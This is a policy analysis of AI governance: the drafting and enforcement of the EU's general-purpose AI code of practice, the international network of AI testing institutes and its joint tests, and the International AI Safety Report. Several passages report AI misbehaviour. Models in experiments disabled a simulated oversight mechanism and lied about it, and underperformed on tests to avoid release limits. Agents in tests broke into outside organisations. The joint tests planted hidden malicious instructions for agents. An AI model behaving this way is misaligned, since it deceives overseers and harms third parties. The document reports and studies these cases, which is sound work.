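The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024, after a public consultation with 427 submissions. Participants had two weeks to comment and sent 354 responses. The second draft came out on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January, and drew 336 responses. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which gives these totals, followed on 11 March, about three weeks later than planned. The Act required the finished code by 2 May. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission published it in July, three weeks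 before the duties took effect.

A closing message to participants, posted online by the picture agencies' association CEPIC, gives higher final figures of more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and more than 1,600 responses across the three drafts. If those responses include only comments on the drafts, the third draft drew about 900, more than the first two together. Many participants wrote nothing in the early rounds. Even if every response to the first draft came from a different participant, about two-thirds of the original thousand did not send one.

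### Which risks a company has to assess

One of the main disputes was over the list of risks. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required signatories to treat six risks as systemic, including large-scale illegal discrimination. The chairs asked participants which other risks to add, and what to do about AI-generated child abuse images and intimate images made without consent.

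Five weeks later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) answered part of that question by dividing the risks into those that every signatory had to assess and a longer list that signatories only had to consider. The abusive images went on the second list, along with risks to privacy and the reliability of infrastructure.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
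|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Must assess | Must assess | Must assess |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Must assess | Must assess | Must assess |
| Loss of control over a model | Must assess | Must assess | Must assess |
| Large-scale manipulation | Must assess | Must assess | Must assess |
| Automated AI research | Must assess | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
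| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Must assess | Must assess | Company decides |
| Abusive sexual images | Open question | Must consider | Company decides |

Critics of dividing the risks into two groups said the Act does not support ranking them this way, because its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. The dispute intensified when discrimination, which was still in the compulsory group in December, was dropped from it.

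The Act's definition of systemic risk supports arguments on both sides. Discrimination plainly harms fundamental rights, but a systemic risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A weak model can screen job applicants unfairly but probably cannot help design a new pathogen. This is a reasonable ground for treating the two differently, but it does not explain the timing, because the chairs had the same definition when they included discrimination in the first two drafts.

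The final code requires companies to consider risks beyond the four it names. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must first list possible risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then decide which of them are systemic. A company may therefore still choose to assess discrimination, as some groups wanted, but the code no longer requires it.

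The shorter list is closer to what developers were already doing. Of the twelve company safety policies that METR compared in December 2025, only Cohere's and Nvidia's mention discrimination. But the developers did not simply get their own list adopted, since manipulation stayed in the compulsory group throughout, although only Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's policies cover it.

### When outsiders have to test a model

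In the first draft, companies had to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model with systemic risk. The AI Office or a suitable outside body could do the testing. The chairs added questions about this requirement, including when outside testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive, and who would count as a suitable tester in such a young industry.

The third draft narrowed the requirement, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), and gave companies more freedom in how they met the code's aims. It also dropped the performance indicators, which were concrete signs that a company had kept a commitment. One indicator in the second draft was whether a company's website told copyright holders how to complain. The chairs said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. This change may suit the AI Office, which receives the reports, but it leaves outsiders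 with less to check.

The final code kept outside evaluation, with an exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the company has already assessed. The first draft's preamble had already said that companies could do less when a new model was likely to have the same abilities as models already being used safely, so the exception was not purely a late concession to industry.

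Where the exception does not apply, the access can be extensive. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy for an imaginary developer following the code. As part of its monitoring after release, the developer gives independent evaluators the most capable versions of its model with minimal safeguards, along with records of the model's reasoning. UK AISI, by contrast, has to ask companies for a version without safeguards each time.

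Deciding who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator has taken much longer. The chairs asked about suitable evaluators in November 2024, but by October 2026, more than a year after the developers' duties began, the AI Office had only a provisional answer. It had presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026. Evaluators would need to understand the particular danger and be skilled in testing, and the developer could have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, describes the experts' response as positive but records some concerns, and the office may still change its views.

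### Did developers have privileged access?

Developers took part in the general meetings and also had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies privileged access and had helped them weaken the code.

The Commission's documents show that access was unequal. Companies gave responses at the first workshop on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared, and the chairs listed those responses among the draft's sources. More workshops followed in each round. Other participants mostly met the chairs in large working groups, where, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), they could comment, ask questions and answer the chairs' questions through interactive polls.

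The Commission justified the workshops by saying that developers were the code's "main addressees", since they would have to carry it out. It promised to share minutes with all participants. Member states and members of the European Parliament also had their own meetings with the chairs. The chairs described themselves as independent, and the AI Office had selected them partly because they had no financial interests.

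These are fair answers to part of the complaint. Only a developer can say whether a proposed test would take its engineers a week or six months, and it may be more candid when critics are not in the room. But a civil society group that reads the minutes afterwards cannot challenge a claim while the chairs are still discussing it. A developer in a small workshop also had a better chance of persuading the chairs than someone who sent one of 354 written responses.

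It is harder to show that the workshops changed the text. Between the first draft and the final code, the chairs removed discrimination from the compulsory risks, narrowed outside evaluation and dropped the performance indicators. Developers had reason to welcome all three changes, but they could have obtained them through written comments. The chairs may also have wanted a shorter and more workable code themselves, since the third draft's stated aims included simplifying the text.

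Some developers made the opposite complaint, that the code went too far. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and included measures far beyond the scope of the Act. Meta also argued that the rules stifle innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, was less critical of an earlier version. He wrote in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the most demanding requirements were mostly feasible for big companies, though he had reservations about the draft.

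Meta's refusal to sign is some evidence that the companies did not write the code to suit themselves. The watchdogs' charge could still be true, since a company can help weaken a text and then decline to sign it.

### Who signed, and what changed in company policies

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta did not sign the code but has the same legal duties as the others.

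The Commission offered signatories more legal certainty and a "reduced administrative burden". EUbusiness reported that the Commission also said the AI Office would work closely with developers in the first year, especially those that followed the code. A company's lawyers could therefore recommend signing the code even if its managers cared little about the contents.

Mistral signed the code after promising a safety framework at Seoul and then publishing none. The code commits it to the same kind of document, which it must submit to a regulator, the AI Office. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it has done so, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only where necessary.

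The companies' published policies give an incomplete picture for the same reason, but they are the best evidence available. The table compares the code's four compulsory risks with the dangers that METR found covered in the signatories' policies in December 2025, five months after the final code.

| Signatory | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control or a related danger | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
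| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Automated AI research | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Automated AI research | No |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Misalignment, automated AI research | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Advanced autonomy | No |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical | Yes | AI self-improvement | No |
| xAI (safety chapter only) | Yes | Yes | Loss of control | No |

Most of these entries match concerns the companies already had, so they are weak evidence of the code's influence. Manipulation is a better test, because the code requires developers to address it and most had left it out. Google DeepMind added it to its framework in September 2025, two months after the final code was published, which is consistent with the code having had an effect. The other five had not added it to their public policies, though they may have covered it in their submissions to the AI Office.

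METR's sample policy shows what full adoption would involve. In it, an imaginary developer defines levels of risk for each danger, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and estimates when they will reach it. The developer repeats the full assessment of its most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when it will release a better one within a month. METR revised the August 2025 version in November. The revision also draws on California's Senate Bill 53 and adds reports on the risks of models that the company uses internally. METR compared the two versions and marked which passages came from the code, the California law or elsewhere.

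METR wrote the sample itself, so the sample is not evidence that any real company changed its policy. METR also warns that it does not believe the sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels. The overlap with the California law makes the code's separate effect harder to identify.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. The EU had agreed to delay other parts of the AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but Lawfare notes that the delay does not directly affect these powers. Two weeks before they took effect, the Commission adopted detailed rules for evaluating models and conducting proceedings, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026).

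On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The requests covered security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and included extra questions for companies whose models carry systemic risk.

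The Commission's tone hardened after the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for these companies to get their house in order. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier also mentioned recalling models, which the Commission had not publicly raised before in connection with specific incidents.

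In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

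The Commission may not have the authority to act on the answers. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act exempts research, so it would not cover what happens during a company's own testing. However, the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, count a model's life from the start of its main training run and require companies to assess risks throughout. The third draft of the code likewise committed signatories to start assessing and reducing risks during development. If the lawyers are right, Meta had a point when it said that the code went beyond the Act. But both incidents happened during testing and harmed outsiders, which shows why the chairs wanted the code to cover development.

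In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission had announced no fine or withdrawal by then. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further where necessary, from evaluating models to removing them from the market. They also warned that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

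That would require more staff. A Commission official told Soares that in July the AI Office had 145 employees, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed adding 38 employees, but this depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that had called for active enforcement before August, advised the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission faced criticism in Europe over the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it.

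American pressure may make the Commission more cautious. In July, when it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. A large fine against OpenAI or Anthropic, which are also American, could start a trade dispute that the AI Office has no power to settle.

### What the law adds to the talks

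A company that refused to sign at Seoul lost some goodwill but kept its freedom. Meta could refuse to sign the European code, but the Act's duties would still apply to it. Companies therefore had a reason to join the drafting even if they disliked the idea, because the Act would bind them whether or not they helped to interpret it.

The law also made it harder for companies to block an agreement. If the largest developers had all stayed away from Seoul, there would have been no meaningful pledge. The AI Office could still have a usable code without Meta, and the Act's duties would have begun in August 2025 even if every company had refused to sign. The chairs still needed most of the big companies to sign, because if none did, the office's small staff would have had to judge each company's methods separately.

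The code's legal stakes gave developers more reason to fight over its wording, since a regulator may later compare their conduct with every indicator and fixed requirement. Several companies signed the Seoul promise to stop and later weakened it, whereas the code's drafters gave up some of the provisions that were easiest to check before anyone signed. Legal backing can therefore make a negotiated text less ambitious but make its remaining provisions more likely to matter.

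The difference is clearest when a company provides too little access or information. When Anthropic declined to submit a model to UK AISI in September 2026, the institute could ask again or wait. The AI Office could respond to inadequate documents with a formal request, and take stronger measures if the answers were poor. The public does not yet know whether the companies' replies were better than the documents they had volunteered.

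The Act alone would have required the companies to test their models and report incidents, so the drafting process deserves credit only for what the code added, mainly details such as the four named risks, the levels of danger and the rule on outside evaluators. Some of these details may also affect companies that did not sign the code. Mätzler reads the first requests as a sign that the AI Office expects every provider to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If the office holds to that, Meta, which did not sign, will have to do much of what the code describes.

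## The international network of institutes and its joint tests

The group that began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is trying to agree on how to test AI. It links the institutes, or similar public offices, of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most members, unlike the EU AI Office, have no power to fine developers.

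The network's founding text is the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), from the summit that May. Germany and Italy signed it, but when the American government confirmed the members that September, it left both out and added Kenya, which had not signed. CSIS, in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), noted that the text set no specific goals and only listed what cooperation "may include", such as sharing information and building tests together. CSIS urged the members to settle on priorities and deadlines, because joint projects take up the time of a few qualified officials.

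The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US institute as chair. Developers, academics and civil society groups also attended. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) gave itself four tasks: research on the risks and abilities of advanced AI, best practice for testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and helping countries at all levels of development to take part. It qualified all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Governments and foundations also committed more than $11 million to research on the risks of AI-generated content, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. Since then, however, the Network's main published work has been about testing.

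### A name without "safety"

The members met again in San Diego in December 2025, and the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name on 9 December, along with Britain's new role as coordinator.

In 2024 the members' stated purpose was to understand the risks of advanced AI and minimise harm. They now write mainly about building trust so that businesses and governments adopt AI. The American institute was more direct about its own aims in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), saying it takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". It had dropped "safety" from its own name six months before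 the San Diego meeting, so the network's new name probably made it easier for the Americans to stay.

### Three joint tests

The Network has run three joint tests, all intended mainly to improve the members' methods.

| Test | Led by | Models | Subject | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented answers, multilingual ability | Several |
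| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Safety rules in different languages, cyber skills | 10 |
| July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), UK (cyberattacks) | Four unnamed models, plus two as judges | AI agents | 9, for fraud and data leaks |

In the 2024 pilot, the institutes found that small differences in method could change a model's results. The second test brought up problems with language. Korea AISI lists the test's lessons as subjective grading, imperfect translation and the limits of automatic scoring. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names nine participants in that test, not including the United States.

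The third test was the largest. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that every member except the United States took part. In the half led by Singapore, two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each language, using simulated tools such as email and banking. In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as someone else's chat history. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. The remaining tasks were harmless but carelessly worded, such as a request to post several tweets, one of which contained a password.

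Staff at the institutes marked the results in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Averaged across the languages, the larger agent model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the smaller one in about 23%. The best rate in any language was 57%. In the second test, where models only answered questions, the safe rate reached about 99% in some categories. The two tests used different models and subjects, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that safeguards work less well once a model can act.

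Results were slightly better in English overall, though not for every model or type of task. The Canadian team's work on Farsi shows that a safety score can be misleading. The smaller model's rate of leaking sensitive information was 8 percentage points lower in Farsi than in English. The team concluded that this was because the model was worse at following the malicious instructions and using its tools in Farsi, not because it was more cautious. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

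Two other models graded the same work as the human markers. Their verdicts on whether the agent had passed differed from the humans' in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually more lenient. In one task, they classified a user's request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless.

### What the teams varied

Some teams also changed the test to see whether the results would hold. The Korean team ran the larger agent model at eleven settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. The French team rewrote the instructions for the judge models, removing a step in which the models had to work out what kind of task they were grading, because the testers already knew this.

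In the cyber half, the British, EU and Australian teams ran two openly available models, labelled E and F, on 40 professional-level hacking exercises and 79 generally easier ones. Each model attempted every exercise ten times. The choice of exercises affected success far more than anything else the teams varied. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference.

Other findings were more useful to testers:

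- The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Model F solved 45 of the 79 easier exercises on some attempts and failed them on others, so a single attempt would have said little about its ability.
- Model E used up its whole budget of text in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder exercises, but doubling the budget hardly helped. In more than half of all its attempts, it repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next.
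- On the easier exercises, there were signs of a fault in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. In one exercise the instructions gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail.

In the report's detailed analysis, a higher temperature lowered Model E's success rate and did not change Model F's. The report's summary and the version on the British institute's website, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, reverse the two models. The Singapore-led half ran each model only once per language, without the repeated attempts that proved so informative in the cyber half.

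The institutes changed their methods from one test to the next. After the second, they used two judge models instead of one, recorded more than a pass or fail, and left the judges' verdicts off the human markers' sheets, because participants had said that seeing the verdicts could sway a marker. These changes came directly from working together. A single institute would also have struggled to find staff who could check an agent's work in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. South Korea and Singapore have since jointly tested whether agents leak data in customer service and office work, as Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes.

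### From San Diego to the first guidance

The San Diego meeting took place alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and people from industry and technical organisations joined the discussions. Two months later the Network published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Most are basic good practice, such as that testers should decide what to measure before they start and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. The members could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be, or how much testers should publish when a method might help someone misuse a model.

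In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul, again alongside a research conference. Industry leaders and civil society organisations also attended. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the meeting and the completion of the Network's first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance is for outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments, and it covers existing tests that a computer can score.

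Its most specific advice is on how to get the best performance from a model without distorting the result. Testers should divide the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring how the model behaves, about 70–80% for adjusting their instructions and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only. A tester who adjusts the instructions on the same questions that produce the score may report an ability that the model doesn't show on new questions. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It also advises testers to compare automatic grades with human ones on a sample, keep complete logs, and run small trials first to catch faults.

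The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results or build new tests. It also excludes tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. Even within this narrow subject, the Network has not decided which steps a tester with little money should prioritise, or whether a cheaper test that uses less computing power counts as good practice. No one knows, also, how to measure whether a model has recognised that it is being tested if its output doesn't mention the test.

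At the launch, UK AISI and the Australian government described the intended users but named no organisation that had committed to following the guidance. Much of the advice was already available. The Network built on a draft by the US institute and refers readers to the British institute's methods for more detail. Its main contribution was getting ten members to endorse a common version, which may matter most to a new testing organisation choosing between national guides.

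### Little sign of an effect on developers

The joint tests gave developers little reason to change anything. The first two used models that anyone could download, and the institutes withheld the names of the models in the third, so customers and journalists could not ask a company about a poor score. Seah and colleagues report lessons for testers but do not describe any developer fixing a model as a result. Companies have fixed flaws after British and American government tests, but those tests took place under separate arrangements with each company.

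The Network could still affect developers indirectly, by improving the tests that others run on their models. The European code of practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the Network's guidance shows testers how to achieve this. In 2024 CSIS thought the AI Office might draw on the Network's work when preparing the code. But the code was finished a year before the guidance, so any influence would have to be on how companies and outside evaluators now apply the code.

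### Scope, access and membership

The guidance covers some of the easiest tests to standardise, while the greatest dangers may come from agents, systems that act on their own. The Network tested agents in July 2025 but left them out of its first guidance a year later. In the incident UK AISI disclosed in August 2026, its agents attacked real organisations during this kind of test. The members can fairly reply that they needed to agree on simple tests first, and they plan to give particular attention to agents in their next guidance. At this pace, though, the guidance may describe systems that developers have already replaced.

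Participants in international AI meetings in the summer of 2026 generally agreed on the need for independent evaluators beyond the institutes and for more data on how AI performs in real use, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The Network's decision to write for outside testers partly addresses the first need.

Members do not share access to unreleased models. The mission statement mentions sharing the results of national tests "as appropriate", but not the models themselves. This limits the risk of leaks, but leaves members such as Kenya dependent on what the better-connected institutes choose to tell them. It also left the Network with no formal role when Britain nearly lost early access to American models in autumn 2026, although Britain and the United States are both members.

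China is the most significant country that has not joined the network. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), published by the think tank IAPS before the first meeting, discussed including China and also AI companies. Brookings reports that China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI. A smaller group of governments can probably agree faster and speak more freely about security. But Chinese testers, who can read the published guidance, had no say in it, and China is unlikely to adopt a method that the American institute promotes partly to counter authoritarian influence.

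The Network also depends on the United States, though less than it seemed to in its first year. The second and third tests went ahead without it, and Britain now coordinates the group. American officials still attended the Vancouver meeting in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, and hosted the San Diego meeting. The cyber test used software from the US institute, and the guidance is based on an American draft. If the United States left, the other members could keep testing public models in many languages, but they would lose a major source of methods and their link with the government that has the most influence over the leading developers.

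### The missing link to formal standards

The Network's guidance is advisory, whereas regulators and buyers can write formal standards into laws and contracts. In 2024, CSIS asked how the Network would work with bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. It warned that companies could face prohibitive costs if ten jurisdictions each demanded different proof that a product is safe. Shared definitions would let governments set different limits on the same scale, as they do for cars and aircraft.

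Two years later, UK AISI wrote that the Network's work would require coordination with standards bodies, but it announced no agreement with one. So far, individual members have done the work on standards, through NIST's early drafts and UK AISI's proposals for developers. A standards body could start from the Network's guidance on how to run a test, but it would need another source for how to interpret the score, which a regulator must know before acting on it.

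## The International AI Safety Report and agreement among experts

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and which methods reduce them. It addresses disagreement about how worrying test results are, which can persist even when institutes agree on how to run the tests.

At the Bletchley summit, thirty nations agreed to support an international report on AI safety. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Britain will provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home. In 2026 staff at UK AISI still ran the secretariat, with Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio works.

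### Who has the last word

The UK government said the principles behind the report drew on similar efforts, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules. Bengio, as chair, appoints the writers and makes the final decision on scope, content and wording. Each participating country nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts and meets at least twice for each edition.

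Governments have more power over the text of the IPCC's reports than over the International AI Safety Report. They approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, so they can delay a sentence but find it awkward to disown one later. Governments cannot block sentences in Bengio's report and do not have to endorse them. Its expert panel is not fully independent of governments, however, since in January 2025 it included officials from the American Commerce Department, the EU AI Office and an Emirati ministry, alongside academics.

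Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, explains that he excluded companies from the interim version of May 2024 to avoid conflicts of interest. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, lists 14 companies as reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The 2026 edition had 18 company reviewers. OpenAI had joined, but Zhipu was no longer a reviewer, and no other Chinese developer took part. About 30 civil society groups also reviewed that edition.

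The writers considered companies' comments on the 2025 edition and used some of them, so the British government went too far when it wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". It would be fairer to say that no company or government could impose its wording. The writers mark references from AI companies with an asterisk, so readers can see where the evidence depends on the developers' own research.

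Panel members who still disagree with a near-final draft can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Only Ireland's member, Ciarán Seoighe, did so in the interim version. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would think the outlook bleak whatever they did. He also considered the omission of human rights assessments significant and asked that future editions cover them. Neither full edition has a separate section for dissent.

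### The American withdrawal

The interim version had 75 contributors and the January 2025 edition had 96, with panel members from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The February 2026 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), lists more than 100 experts but only 29 countries. The United States is missing, although it nominated a Commerce Department official for both earlier versions.

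Bengio said that the Americans had commented on drafts but declined to sign the final text. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were withdrawing from another international project. If they objected, a footnote explaining why would have let readers weigh the objection. The report doesn't need American approval, but most of the leading developers are American, and their government is now the only Bletchley participant that does not back the report.

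### Loss of control in three editions

Experts disagree widely about whether people could lose control of AI. The International AI Safety Report defines "loss of control" as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. All three versions of the report cover the subject.

| Edition | Expert views on likelihood | Current systems |
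|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | Implausible; likely; or unlikely but severe enough to consider | No significant risk, because their abilities are limited |
| January 2025 | Implausible; likely; or of modest likelihood but severe enough to consider | No meaningful risk, but rudimentary forms of some relevant abilities |
| February 2026 | Implausible; or likely enough to merit attention, given the severity | Early signs of relevant abilities, below the level needed |

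The middle position moved from low to modest likelihood between the first two versions, and the third version merged it with the view of the more worried experts. Opinion seems to have shifted, but none of the three summaries gives the number of experts who hold each view, so readers cannot tell whether half the experts or only a few find the scenario implausible.

The report is more useful for understanding why experts disagree. In 2024 its discussion of losing control of AI relied heavily on theory. Some mathematical models suggest that many AI agents with a goal would resist being switched off, because they could not reach the goal afterwards. But most of this work assumes the goal is chosen at random, whereas developers have considerable influence over a real system's goal. The report added that researchers had no agreed method for estimating the likelihood of losing control.

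The 2025 International AI Safety Report split the risk of losing control of AI into two questions: whether AI systems will gain the abilities needed to undermine human control, and whether they would use them that way. It listed ten such abilities, including deception and self-replication. It concluded that systems are unlikely to have sufficient abilities within several years unless progress is extremely rapid, in which case the possibility can't be ruled out. Sceptics and pessimists could both accept this conclusion while disagreeing about how fast AI will progress.

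The 2026 edition adds a third question, about where people deploy AI systems and what they allow the systems to do. A system that can rent computing power has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks. This edition also draws on more experiments. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would restrict their release.

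Bengio and colleagues also report that models showing such behaviour typically failed in basic ways or were caught, and that agents could not yet work alone for long enough to escape control. People who trust monitoring can cite these failures, though those who don't can still point to the trend. The report has narrowed a general disagreement to questions that researchers can study, but it has not settled how likely the worst outcome is.

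### Citation and influence

Governments have given the report plenty of publicity. Its organisers presented the interim version at the Seoul summit and the first full edition in Paris, and timed the second for the summit in India in February 2026. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), for example, introduces an update to the report and names Australia's panel member and the contributing Australian organisations.

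None of this shows that the report changed any government's decisions. The first full edition came out shortly before the Paris summit, where governments still agreed on no shared limits on risk. Andy Burnham's cabinet committee on AI followed talks with UK AISI and company heads. The report may have informed those talks, but governments also receive private briefings, which are newer and more specific than a published summary of research.

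The European code of practice is a more plausible case of influence. Its signatories must assess four dangers, and the interim report, published before the drafting began, had a section on each. Bengio also led the code's group on technical ways to reduce risk. But the overlap in dangers doesn't show that the drafters took their list from the report. Companies' safety policies already covered several of the four, and the report also had a section on bias, while the final code left discrimination to each company's judgement.

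Company policies seem to have influenced the report more than the reverse. The 2026 edition discusses the safety frameworks that developers published around the Seoul deadline.

### Pace, people and the refusal to recommend

The writers finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model that were far better than earlier ones on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note saying that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought one of those results was out of reach. He warned that AI had become more capable since the team wrote its risk assessments.

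The team published two shorter Key Updates, in October and November 2025, to keep up with the field. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl conceded that a single yearly report was no longer enough. The updates helped, but events overtook the 2026 edition as well. It described most behaviour relevant to loss of control as something researchers had seen in laboratory settings, but the break-in at Hugging Face followed within six months.

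Another difficulty is that Bengio, who picks the writers and settles the wording, has publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The rules require him to include a breadth of views, and he has done so among the senior advisers, who include Geoffrey Hinton, who shares his fears, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of dramatic predictions about AI. But Bengio can keep a sentence that advisers object to. Seoighe's complaint about the tone shows that at least one government's nominee thought the balance was wrong.

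The report also makes no policy recommendations, so a minister who reads it gets a list of challenges but no advice on which to tackle first. The case for this restraint is fairly strong, because experts nominated by China, the EU and Saudi Arabia could hardly have agreed on one set of policies, and how much risk a society should accept is not a scientific question. The interim version departed from this rule in its conclusion, which invoked the precautionary principle and described an urgent need to put resources into addressing the risks.

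The 2026 edition drops its predecessor's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to focus on risks from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's new scientific panel on AI. This moved the report further from the attention to rights that Seoighe had asked for. The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven broad areas, including human rights, the economy and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

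The two bodies still overlap. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control and announced it that September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief examined the Hugging Face incident about two months after OpenAI confirmed it, much sooner than a yearly report could have.

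### Agreement on research in Singapore

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) records where experts agree on what researchers should work on next, rather than on what the evidence shows. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025. The paper combined research proposals from Bengio's report with others from developers, academics, UK AISI and NIST. The participants then commented over several rounds, in writing and in person, and the final text kept to points of broad agreement.

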